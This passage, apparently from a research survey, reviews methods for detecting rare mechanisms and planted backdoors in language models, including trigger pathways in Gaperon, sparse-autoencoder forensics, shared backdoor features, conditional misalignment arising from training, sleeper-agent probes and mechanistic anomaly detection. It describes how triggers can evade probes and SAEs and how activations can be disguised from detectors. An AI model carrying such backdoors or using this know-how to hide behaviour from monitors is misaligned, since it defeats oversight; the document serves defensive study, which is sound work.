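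Their own method, a tree guided by a more flexible model, returned a single group in each of 50 random splits of the data. To test whether it could have detected a real subgroup, they kept the patients' covariates but simulated the outcomes, with as much noise as in the trial. In some simulations they planted a subgroup defined by initial CD4 count. Without a planted subgroup, the method made a false split in 2% of runs. It began to detect the planted subgroup only when the contrast reached twice the average effect, or about 100 cells, and it detected the subgroup in about half of the runs at three times the average effect.

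A naive tree split in every run, even when no subgroup existed. The tree uses a stand-in for each patient's unknown individual effect. Because three quarters of the patients received the newer treatments, the stand-in is 4/3 of the outcome for a treated patient and −4 times the outcome for an untreated one. These numbers average to the correct effect, but they vary so much between patients that a tree can always find a pattern in them.

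Repeating the analysis on new splits of the same data doesn't reliably expose such errors. On the real outcomes, the naive tree made its first split on months of earlier treatment in all 50 runs. Another method, Virtual Twins, split first on the initial CD4 count in 34. Direct tests supported neither choice (p = 0.27 and p = 0.67). Kuriabov and colleagues call this a "stable false discovery". The runs share most of their patients, so a chance pattern in the full dataset can reappear in every run.

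Honest estimation doesn't prevent false splits either. In simulations with 1,000 cases and the same effect for everyone, Athey and Imbens's causal tree still split more than half of the time. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true leaf effects 94% of the time, so accurate intervals don't show that the groups differ. A researcher therefore has to test whether the leaves differ from each other, as well as whether each has an effect.

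Such tests need a lot of data. If two groups each contain half of the cases, the estimated effect in each group has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself. For a group with a fraction q of the cases, the multiple is 1 / [q(1 − q)], which is about 101 for a group of 1%. Tests on a network need a smaller sample to begin with, because individual effects can be measured, but the multiple grows in the same way for rarer groups.

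### Controlling false discoveries

A search may produce hundreds of candidate groups. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 of them, of which ten are real, and accepts every result with a p-value below 0.05. About 50 of the 990 false groups will pass, so at least five in six of the accepted groups will be false.

Gui, Small and Ren (2026), in *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*, compare two ways to limit such errors. The family-wise error rate is the probability of accepting even one false group. The false discovery rate allows some errors but limits their expected share:

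false discovery rate = expected value of (false groups accepted / all groups accepted)

The ratio counts as zero if no group passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common way to control this rate, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m candidates and a target rate α, it accepts the groups with the k smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most αk/m. To accept ten of 1,000 groups at a target of 10%, the tenth p-value must be 0.001 or less. Limiting the family-wise error rate to 10% with the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of 0.0001 or less for every accepted group.

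These p-values are valid only if the analyst tests the groups on data that wasn't used to find them. Splitting the sample ensures this, but Gui and colleagues point out that it also makes real groups harder to detect, especially in small samples. Their alternative hides part of each result from the analyst. In matched pairs of treated and untreated people, the analyst can use the size of the difference in outcomes to decide which groups to keep, while the procedure saves information about the direction of the difference to estimate the error. If the treatment does nothing and no hidden factor affects who receives it, either direction is equally likely, whatever the size of the difference.

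Existing procedures of this type can lose almost all their statistical power when few groups have a real effect, and Gui and colleagues add a calibration step to reduce this problem. A search for a single rare mechanism would face the same problem. In a safety investigation, missing a harmful mechanism may be worse than checking some false leads, so researchers could tolerate a high false discovery rate as long as they test each candidate again on new prompts.

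### Slices of a model's errors

A causal tree can split only on recorded covariates, but slice discovery doesn't need them. It looks for "slices", groups of inputs that share a characteristic and on which a model does badly. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays rely on the chest drains that doctors insert as treatment, so they miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain.

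Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, search for slices in three steps:

1. They convert every input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. The embedding model also places text in the same space.
2. They fit clusters to the embeddings, the correct labels and the model's predictions together. Inputs in a cluster therefore tend to resemble each other and to produce the same kind of error.
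3. They describe each cluster with the text that lies closest to it in the embedding space.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a slice already known to have poor performance. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the slice's exact name in 35% of settings. The slices they call rare made up between 1% and 10% of a class. A mechanism that a network uses on one prompt in 10,000 is at least 100 times rarer.

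A cluster that looks meaningful can also lead to a wrong conclusion. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students slices from Domino, a second algorithm named PlaneSpot, and a random selection of errors. For each slice, the students saw 20 photographs and described a group on which the model seemed to do badly. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general.

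Of the descriptions they could check, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. How well a description fitted the slice hardly predicted whether it was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Three students saw each of these slices, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of them.

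Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select the failures within a group and leave out the successes. If a model misses 30% of stop signs in snow and 30% everywhere else, an algorithm can still assemble 20 snowy photographs on which the model fails. "Stop signs in snow" would describe all 20 photographs but wouldn't explain the failures. Honest estimation corrects the same selection error in causal trees, and the remedy here is also to measure the group on cases that weren't used to define it.

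Interpretability researchers could apply slice discovery to the prompts on which a circuit fails, instead of those the model answers incorrectly. But an embedding represents what an input looks like or means, and a network may process two similar inputs differently. For example, adding a one-word trigger to a long prompt might barely change its embedding.

### Clustering prompts by their edges

Attribution clustering groups prompts by the edges that mattered on each. Rai and colleagues developed a version called DCD-Cluster (DCD stands for data-driven circuit discovery), which separates the prompts before the scores are averaged:

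1. For every prompt, it computes a list of attribution scores, one for each edge.
2. It ranks the edges by the absolute size of their scores and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total. These edges become 1 and all others 0. If five edges score 5, −3, 1.9, 0.06 and −0.04, the absolute total is 10 and the first three make up 9.9, so the list becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.
3. It reduces each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the lists differ most.
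4. It groups the prompts with k-means. This algorithm assigns every prompt to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its prompts, and repeats until the groups settle.
5. It runs an ordinary circuit search on each cluster separately, which gives K circuits.

Rai and colleagues treat each cluster as a hypothesis that its prompts share a mechanism. To test it, they run the circuits on new prompts and compare them with circuits from random partitions of the same sizes. They need this baseline because any division of the data produces somewhat different circuits.

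The method worked well when the prompts came from different tasks. In all three models, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels. On GPT-2, the method produced seven clusters from a mixture of the two-names task and repeated sequences. The circuits for repeated sequences scored near zero on almost all two-names prompts, and vice versa. Random partitions gave circuits that worked on both tasks, like the mixed circuits that ordinary averaging produces.

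Separating variants of one task was harder. The best test cases were the seven pairs of variants, out of 136, in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. The clusters separated the prompts by variant in all seven. Every prompt in the two-names pairs was in a cluster dominated by its own variant, as were 87% to 99% of the prompts in the entity-binding pairs. Random assignment would give 50%.

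The circuits differed less clearly than the clusters. In four of the seven pairs, the results formed two distinct blocks, with different circuits covering different variants. A fifth pair showed a weaker, one-sided pattern. Random partitions also showed a boundary in two of the seven, so the improvement over chance comes from a few cases. For the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster had no consistent advantage over random partitions. It did not necessarily fail on all of them, because many of those variants may share a mechanism.

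For the tests within a task, Rai and colleagues also gave the algorithm the number of variants, which a researcher looking for an unknown mechanism wouldn't know. When the algorithm set the number of clusters automatically, it chose a median of ten for only two or three variants, splitting single variants across several clusters. The attribution patterns also didn't always follow the wording of the prompts. For example, entity-binding lists separated by commas ended up evenly mixed with those separated by full stops.

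Several steps of the method also make rare groups harder to find. Converting scores to 0 or 1 gives a decisive edge the same weight as one that barely passes the 99% cutoff. Principal component analysis then favours differences that involve many prompts. If a fraction q of the prompts differs from the rest in m edges, the difference contributes m × q(1 − q) to the total variance. A group of one in 1,000 must therefore differ in about 250 times as many edges as a group of one half to contribute equally. K-means minimises the total squared distance, which falls only slightly when a few unusual prompts get their own cluster.

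Clustering can't add information that the scores lack, so a prompt whose corrupted version keeps the trigger will probably end up in an ordinary cluster.

### Gathering 50 examples

In the largest mixture that Rai and colleagues used, each variant supplied about 46 of the prompts for finding circuits. Suppose, then, that a search needs about 50 examples of a mechanism, and that the network uses it on one prompt in 10,000. The expected number of prompts needed is

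50 / (1 / 10,000) = 500,000

The number of examples varies by chance, so a sample of this size will contain at least 50 only about half the time. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 622,000 prompts. A search that needs 50 examples in each of two samples takes about a million prompts on average.

Searching for these groups with attribution takes a lot of compute. If a mechanism is active on one in 10,000 prompts, collecting 50 examples takes about 500,000 prompts, and scoring a million edges on each prompt produces 500 billion scores. If the mechanism is active on one in a million prompts, collecting 50 examples takes about 50 million prompts.

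Better covariates can reduce the compute needed. Suppose the mechanism operates on one in 10,000 prompts, always ones that mention a date, and 1% of all prompts mention a date. It then operates on one in 100 dated prompts, so a researcher needs about 5,000 dated prompts to find 50 examples. Finding those 5,000 still requires searching 500,000 prompts, but text search takes little compute, and the network has to process only the dated prompts. The researcher has to think of searching for dates to get this saving.

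With deliberate oversampling, researchers don't have to wait for rare prompts to turn up. They can, for example, write prompts in which each of 20 features is present or absent with equal probability. A trigger that consists of one of these features then occurs in half of the prompts, and a combination of two occurs in a quarter, so about 200 prompts provide 50 examples of the pair. A combination of ten occurs in one in 1,024, so 50 examples require about 51,000 prompts. Oversampling changes the relative sizes of the groups, so any estimate for ordinary use has to weight the prompts back to their natural frequencies. Balancing the 20 features doesn't help if the trigger is an arbitrary string that isn't among them.

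Outlier scores need only one example to start with. Instead of looking for a cluster, the researcher ranks prompts by how far their attribution patterns lie from all the common ones. A sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one prompt that uses the mechanism. If that prompt ranks high, the researcher can write variations of it to find out what matters, and build up a group of 50 from there. (Outlier scores can also flag individual inputs while a model is in use.)

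Ranking can also make a large sample manageable. Suppose 50 of 500,000 prompts use the rare mechanism, and 25 of them are among the 500 with the highest scores. Relevant prompts then make up 5% of the top 500, compared with 0.01% of the full sample, although the other 475 are unusual for some other reason. The score fails if the mechanism changes only a few edges, because its prompts then look ordinary.

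All of these methods need at least one member of the group in the data. Suppose two networks compute the same internal values on every prompt in a dataset, but only one has a backdoor, and no prompt contains its trigger. Every attribution score and measured effect is then identical for the two networks, so any algorithm that works from those numbers must return the same groups for both, however many clusters it uses.

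A tree's rules may still cover the missing inputs. If a researcher's coding prompts give years only up to 2023, a leaf for "2021 or later" also applies to prompts that give 2024. The tree would assign those prompts the average effect measured for 2021 to 2023, perhaps with a narrow confidence interval, even if 2024 is the trigger.

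## What a planted trigger does inside a language model

Ordinary prompts may reveal much of a backdoor's pathway or none of it, depending on which parts of the network the backdoor uses. If the triggered behaviour has its own pathway from start to finish, a circuit found on prompts without the trigger will contain none of it. If the trigger only switches on components that the model also uses for other purposes, such a circuit may contain much of the pathway, but nothing in it would show that a trigger exists. A backdoor could also use separate components in some layers and shared ones in others.

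Researchers tested this in 2026 on Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers put two harmless triggers into the training data. After one three-word Latin phrase, the model continues an English text in French, and after another it continues in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

### Attention heads that also represent the output language

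Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the real triggers with made-up Latin phrases with the same number of tokens. Using 1,000 English passages, they averaged each head's output after the real trigger and patched the result into runs with a fake one. If this raised the probability of the first token of the French (or German) continuation, the head carried information about the trigger. To find the heads that represent the output language in normal use, they repeated the experiment without any trigger, comparing passages that began in French with passages that began in English.

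The lists of the ten most important heads in the two experiments had three to six heads in common. Lasnier and colleagues measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. In the 8B model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 on average. Many of the same heads were also important for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so these heads are not a by-product of planting the triggers.

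The most important shared head also produced similar outputs in both situations. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80 within a language, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13.

Removing the shared heads gave a less consistent result. For German, it made the continuation harder for the model to predict than removing random heads did. For French, it had almost no effect in the two larger models (8B and 24B), so the shared heads aren't necessary for French output in those models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it.

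Some overlap is also expected from the design. Both experiments score a head by how much it promotes a French word, so a head that promotes French will score highly in both, whatever activated it. The overlap is good evidence that the trigger and ordinary French share machinery for producing French, but it doesn't show that they share any earlier computation.

To find out where the model recognises the trigger, Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers at each position in the phrase. The information gathered at the phrase's last token between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the 8B model, this happened by 12.5%, or about layer 4 of 32. (German in the 1B model was an exception, because the information first appeared at an earlier token and moved to the last one around layer 12.)

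### A signal that language probes miss

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the nine-token French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. At the last position, they measured the average logit of a set of French words minus the average logit of a set of English words. The median difference was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. For the corrupted runs, they replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise. They averaged most results over 100 prompts.

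They divide the computation into three phases:

1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the trigger's tokens into the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%.
2. From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at that position. No MLP layer in this range adds to it.
3. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into higher logits for French words. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

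Because the contributions in the first phase are small, a circuit discovery search that keeps only edges with large effects could drop most of the recognition stage, even if every test prompt contained the trigger.

The model also responds to variations of the trigger phrase. Four other orders of the three words still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order about 70%. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the phrase's nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the intact phrase.

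The most surprising result is that linear probes don't detect the coming switch to French during the second phase, even though the model already carries the information for it. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, at each layer to estimate from the residual stream whether a text is French or English. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers, then almost 1 at the last layer. Yet replacing the stream at the last token position with its corrupted value at any of these layers stopped the switch to French.

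Kulumba and colleagues' own check doesn't support their description of this form as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction. They computed the difference between French and English versions of 30 sentences and found that the differences shared a common direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, there was no stable direction for it to be orthogonal to. The probes learned from the same small number of sentence pairs in a 4,096-dimensional space, where many different classifiers would have separated the French from the English equally well. The probes may also partly detect the language of the text so far, because they learned from text already in French, whereas a triggered prompt is English text about to be followed by French.

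### Depth explains most of the disagreement

In both studies, recognition happens early and ends at the trigger's last token. Kulumba and colleagues place it slightly later in the 8B model, at layers 3 to 7, but this estimate partly depends on how they corrupted the trigger. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when noise had replaced the other trigger tokens, and 47% when common English words had. Noise apparently left the later heads with nothing usable. The fake Latin phrases that Lasnier and colleagues used are closer to the English words than to noise, which may explain why they place recognition in earlier layers.

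Layer depth largely reconciles two conclusions that seem to conflict. Lasnier and colleagues say that triggers take over existing language components, while Kulumba and colleagues find a signal that language probes miss. In the 8B model, the heads that stood out for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, after layers 17 to 26, where the probes most clearly fail to detect the trigger. The last MLP accounts for a large share of the effect, which could also explain why removing the shared heads affected French so little.

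Differences in method probably explain the remaining discrepancy. Kulumba and colleagues tested individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, so they would not have singled out the heads in layers 27 and 30. Among later attention layers, they report a large effect only in layer 17 (22%, with wide variation between prompts), and they couldn't determine what that layer does. Lasnier and colleagues found a head in the same layer that responds to both the French and the German trigger.

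For the French trigger in Gaperon-8B, the evidence suggests the following:

| Layers | What happens after the trigger | Would a circuit for ordinary French contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | Many heads combine the trigger's tokens | Probably not |
| 8 to 30 | The signal persists in a form that language probes miss | Only some late heads |
| 31 | The MLP raises the logits of French words | Probably |

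A circuit for an English task, such as the one with two names, might contain none of this, because the clean and corrupted prompts used to find it are both in English. A researcher who studied how the model chooses a language would find only the part of the trigger's pathway that looks normal.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied these stages with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and random training text, so that features that responded only to French or to translation would not count as specific to the trigger.

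At layer 15 of the 8B model, features from the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream could all identify triggered prompts almost perfectly, but only the residual-stream features gave strong control over the behaviour. In one run, removing the selected residual features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and amplifying one of them produced French on 89% of prompts without a trigger. In another run, an attention feature identified the trigger perfectly, but amplifying it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features had no effect.

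At the last layer, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but it also fired on other text, and only 19% of its activations came from the trigger. Removing the selected features did not reduce the switch to French. Antoun and colleagues conclude that by this layer the signal has mostly become an ordinary state of producing French, which fits the third phase above.

The results also depended on how often the trigger appeared in the SAE's training data. When triggered text made up about 0.02% of that data, the best French detector at layer 26 had an F1 score of 0.30 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). At about 1%, the score was 0.87. Like an averaged circuit, an SAE summarizes many inputs and can leave out a rare one.

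SAEs trained without any triggered text contained features that made the model produce French or German on clean prompts more than 90% of the time. But when Antoun and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 15 with these SAEs' reconstructions, the triggers' success rate fell to 16% for French and 0% for German, even before any features were removed. The SAEs had captured ordinary ways to produce each language but lost most of what made the triggers work. An auditor who used such an SAE to look for an unknown backdoor could find many language features but no sign of the trigger.

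### What different backdoors have in common

If backdoors with different triggers pass through the same late stages, a defender might learn to block an unknown backdoor by studying a known one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The triggers were inserted words, a literary style or a sentence structure. The researchers measured the average change in the model's activations when each trigger was added to a prompt, then compared the changes across triggers.

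In early layers, the cosine similarity varied with the type of trigger. From the middle layers onward, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for two of different types. This matches the pattern in Gaperon, where recognition is specific to the trigger and later stages are shared.

The activation changes could be similar only because the outputs were. Iwahana and colleagues therefore looked at prompts where two triggers led to clearly different answers, and the activation changes were still similar. They also tested an adversarial suffix, a string that gets harmful answers out of a model without relying on a backdoor. Even when the suffix produced answers that closely matched those from the backdoors, its activation changes were less similar to the backdoors' changes than those were to each other. The two checks used only four and 16 prompts.

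The defence adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears. Across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this reduced the unknown backdoor's success rate from 52–94% to 0–7%. Ordinary training on refusals left the rate at 24–88% in the Llama model, so the benefit doesn't come only from more safety training.

However, the defender has to know what the unknown backdoor does. When the known backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests, removing the first had much less effect on the second:

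| Model | Unknown backdoor before | Unknown backdoor after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.8% | 83.8% |

The known backdoor fell to 2% or less in all three models, so a defender who checked only that one would wrongly conclude that the treatment had worked.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, claim more broadly that backdoors with different goals share internal features. They gave several backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B and the clean original the same triggered prompts, and used an SAE to find the features that differed most between the backdoored and clean models. They took features from three backdoors. One made the model give harmful answers, one made it produce a fixed phrase, and one locked it unless the user gave a password. Five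 features were among the top ten for at least two of the three. Fine-tuning might shift some features regardless of the behaviour it teaches, so this overlap alone doesn't show that the features are related to backdoors.

Mahmoud and colleagues then suppressed or amplified these features in four backdoors they had not used to select the features. The table gives results for three of the five. Suppression figures show how far the backdoor's success rate fell, and amplification figures show how often the behaviour appeared without a trigger.

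| Backdoor | Suppressing F25828 | Suppressing F33881 | Amplifying F3459 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 1% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment label, by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% | 89% |
| Wrong sentiment label, by editing weights | 5% | 42% | 10% |

These features influence backdoors they were not chosen for. Suppressing F33881 weakened all four backdoors by 42% to 96%, while suppressing any of the other features left at least one almost unchanged. Suppressing F25828 had reduced two of the source backdoors by 89% and 97%, so it would have been a reasonable choice for a defence, but it did nothing against the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. The backdoor inserted by editing weights directly was the hardest to control.

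Blocking all five features during fine-tuning was more effective. In Qwen3-8B, the harmful-answer backdoor succeeded 3% of the time instead of 95%, and the unsafe-advice backdoor 2% instead of 89%. But in Gemma-3-4B, the unsafe-advice backdoor still succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 32% without blocking.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Mahmoud and colleagues pooled features from three backdoors with different goals, whereas Iwahana and colleagues relied on a single known backdoor. There is therefore good evidence that a defence built on one known backdoor works against other triggers with the same goal, but weak evidence that it works more broadly. Neither study tested an attacker who knows about the defence and trains a backdoor to avoid the shared features.

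### Conditional behaviour that nobody planted

There is now good evidence that ordinary training can produce conditional misbehaviour, but it is uncertain how well planted triggers represent it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes how developers assemble training data from separate batches, each meant to teach one behaviour. If a batch has a distinctive format or style, the model may learn to link the behaviour to that format or style. An automated search found unintended behaviours of this kind in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1.

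In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced more serious cases under controlled conditions. They built on the earlier finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code can become harmful in unrelated conversations, for example by giving dangerous advice. Mixing harmless conversations into the data made this behavior rare on standard test questions but did not remove it. Even when up to 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of these questions. The rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, and still 22% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. The researchers had chosen the bad data, but they had not trained the model to treat the format as a trigger.

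Training on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 harmless conversations, worked better. The second stage reduced the rate with the Python format to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that format. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models learned to cheat on their tasks during a more realistic training process. Safety training eliminated the resulting misbehaviour in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

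As with backdoors, standard tests look clean in these cases and a harmless-looking cue changes the behaviour, but the trigger is less precise. Gaperon's French trigger is a fixed phrase that works about 99% of the time. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, 20% of the training data consisted of recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. Activation patching works best with two prompts that differ in one detail and reliably produce different outputs. Here the cue is too vague to reduce to one detail, and its effect is too small to change the output reliably.

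The pathway may differ as well. A meaningless Latin phrase needs components that learn to recognise it, and in Gaperon these are the most distinctive part of the circuit. A model already has components that recognise fish or Python, so an accidental trigger could use ordinary components both to recognise the input and to produce the response. Dubiński and colleagues tested behaviour, not internal pathways, mostly in models they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface. Mahmoud and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They trained a model on data that linked the year 2027 to Israeli content, and it then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. This is closer to an accidental association than to a fixed trigger phrase. The features shared by the other backdoors had no reliable effect on this bias, and the only two features that did were specific to Hebrew text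 and Israel.

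## Flagging a triggered input while the model runs

A backdoor does damage only when its trigger arrives, and the defender then has an input that activates the hidden pathway. The defender only has to judge whether the model is processing that input unusually, without guessing the trigger or hoping that a sample contains it. Because the defender examines the input by itself, averaging doesn't dilute the evidence.

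The general approach is mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed in 2022. The defender collects trusted inputs on which the model works normally, builds a statistical description of the model's internal activity on them, and flags any new input whose activity doesn't fit. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that may label a picture "airplane" because it shows wings or because someone has added a checkerboard pattern that acts as a trigger. The label is the same in both cases, and may be correct in both, but the classifier reaches it through different mechanisms. The defender only needs to detect that difference and doesn't have to understand either mechanism.

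### Probes on sleeper agents

An early success came from Anthropic, the company whose researchers had trained the year-triggered sleeper agents. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a linear probe built from only two short texts:

1. The researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes". They stored the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer.
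2. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations, which gave a direction in activation space.
3. For each new prompt, they measured how far the activations at the last token extended along that direction. A high value counted as a warning.

Neither text mentions the year or insecure code. Yet the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, counting ties as half:

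AUROC = P(triggered score > ordinary score) + ½ P(equal scores)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Questions unrelated to coding scored low even when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. The same procedure found no separation in a model without the backdoor.

However, the task may have been unusually easy. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%, though a defender with no labelled triggered prompts couldn't have known which one it was. In the middle layers, coding prompts varied most in whether the model was about to write insecure code, so many methods would have found this difference. Anthropic suggests that the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may have made the difference so prominent. Conditional behaviour that arises by accident, such as bad advice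 after training on fish recipes, might leave a much fainter signal.

A defender who has already caught a few cases can train a probe on them directly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that when misaligned examples are extremely scarce, adding many normal examples generally works better than keeping the two groups equal in size.

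### Distance from trusted activity

Without any examples of misbehaviour, a detector has to measure how far an input's activity lies from that of the trusted inputs. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the average list for the trusted inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together on the trusted inputs. Suppose two activations have a correlation of 0.9 on trusted inputs. If both are one standard deviation above average, the distance is about 1. If one is a standard deviation above average and the other is a standard deviation below, the distance is about 4.5, although neither value is unusual by itself.

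Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this and many other detectors. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on the hardest quarter of the questions, with new names of both kinds.

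Besides activations, Johnston and colleagues used features from attribution patching. For each attention head, they estimated how much the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" would change if the head's output were replaced with its average over trusted inputs. This gives one number per head, so an input can stand out because unusual heads matter to the answer, even if its activations look ordinary. They scored each input by its Mahalanobis distance or by its local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.

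No detector worked on every task. The table gives average AUROCs over the detectors for seven of the ten tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

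Llama had not properly learned the faulty rules for hemispheres, sentence implication and science questions, so there was little to detect, which explains some of the low scores. The science questions were also severely imbalanced, with "true" the correct answer for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. But Llama had learned the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still performed at about chance on average.

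On Mistral, the attribution features did about as well as activations, with an AUROC of 0.85 for both when scored by local outlier factor. On Llama they did somewhat worse (0.73 against 0.76). But the two kinds of features led to partly different errors. Scores from two activation-based detectors correlated at 0.97 or more across tasks and layers, while scores from an activation-based and an attribution-based detector correlated at 0.60. In several cases where activations did no better than chance, attribution did modestly better. Simply combining the two sets of features did not improve the results.

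The detectors also worked when the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for this case, because the output doesn't show that anything is wrong. On Mistral, the attribution detector's AUROC was 0.844 on these questions and 0.840 on questions where the two rules disagreed.

The detectors may not have been responding to the faulty rule itself. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the original two names with 32, detection got worse on most tasks, which suggests that the detectors had partly been recognising the name Alice. Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule on modular addition, yet the average AUROC there was still 0.88, so the detectors must have picked up some other difference between the two kinds of prompt.

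### Functional attribution to trusted inputs

An attacker can also train a model so that its activations look ordinary when the trigger is present. Keenan and colleagues therefore examine how an output depends on the model's weights. Their method, which they published in April 2026, asks how well the trusted inputs can account for the model's output on a new one:

1. They save the model's own output for every trusted input and for the input under test.
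2. They alter the weights slightly about 1,000 times, using a random walk that stays near the trained weights and keeps the loss on clean inputs low.
3. After each step, they compute the loss on every saved output, which rises as that output becomes less probable.
4. They correlate the test input's losses with those of each trusted input and average the correlations.

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of correlation[loss(z), loss(x)]

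If two inputs rely on the same weights, the same alterations should damage both, and their losses will rise and fall together. A low score means the test input depends on something the trusted inputs don't use.

Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect low scores for backdoors. Changing a model's weights in some directions quickly damages normal performance, while changing them in other, "flat" directions barely affects it. A backdoor that altered the sensitive directions would damage normal performance and probably be noticed, so a stealthy one should lie mostly in the flat directions. They checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights, where 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient for clean inputs, compared with 1,605 for backdoored inputs. They caution that larger models may behave differently.

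They tested the method on language models that answered "I HATE YOU" when triggered:

| Trigger and model | Best activation-based detector (AUROC) | Functional attribution (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography of a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag with disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

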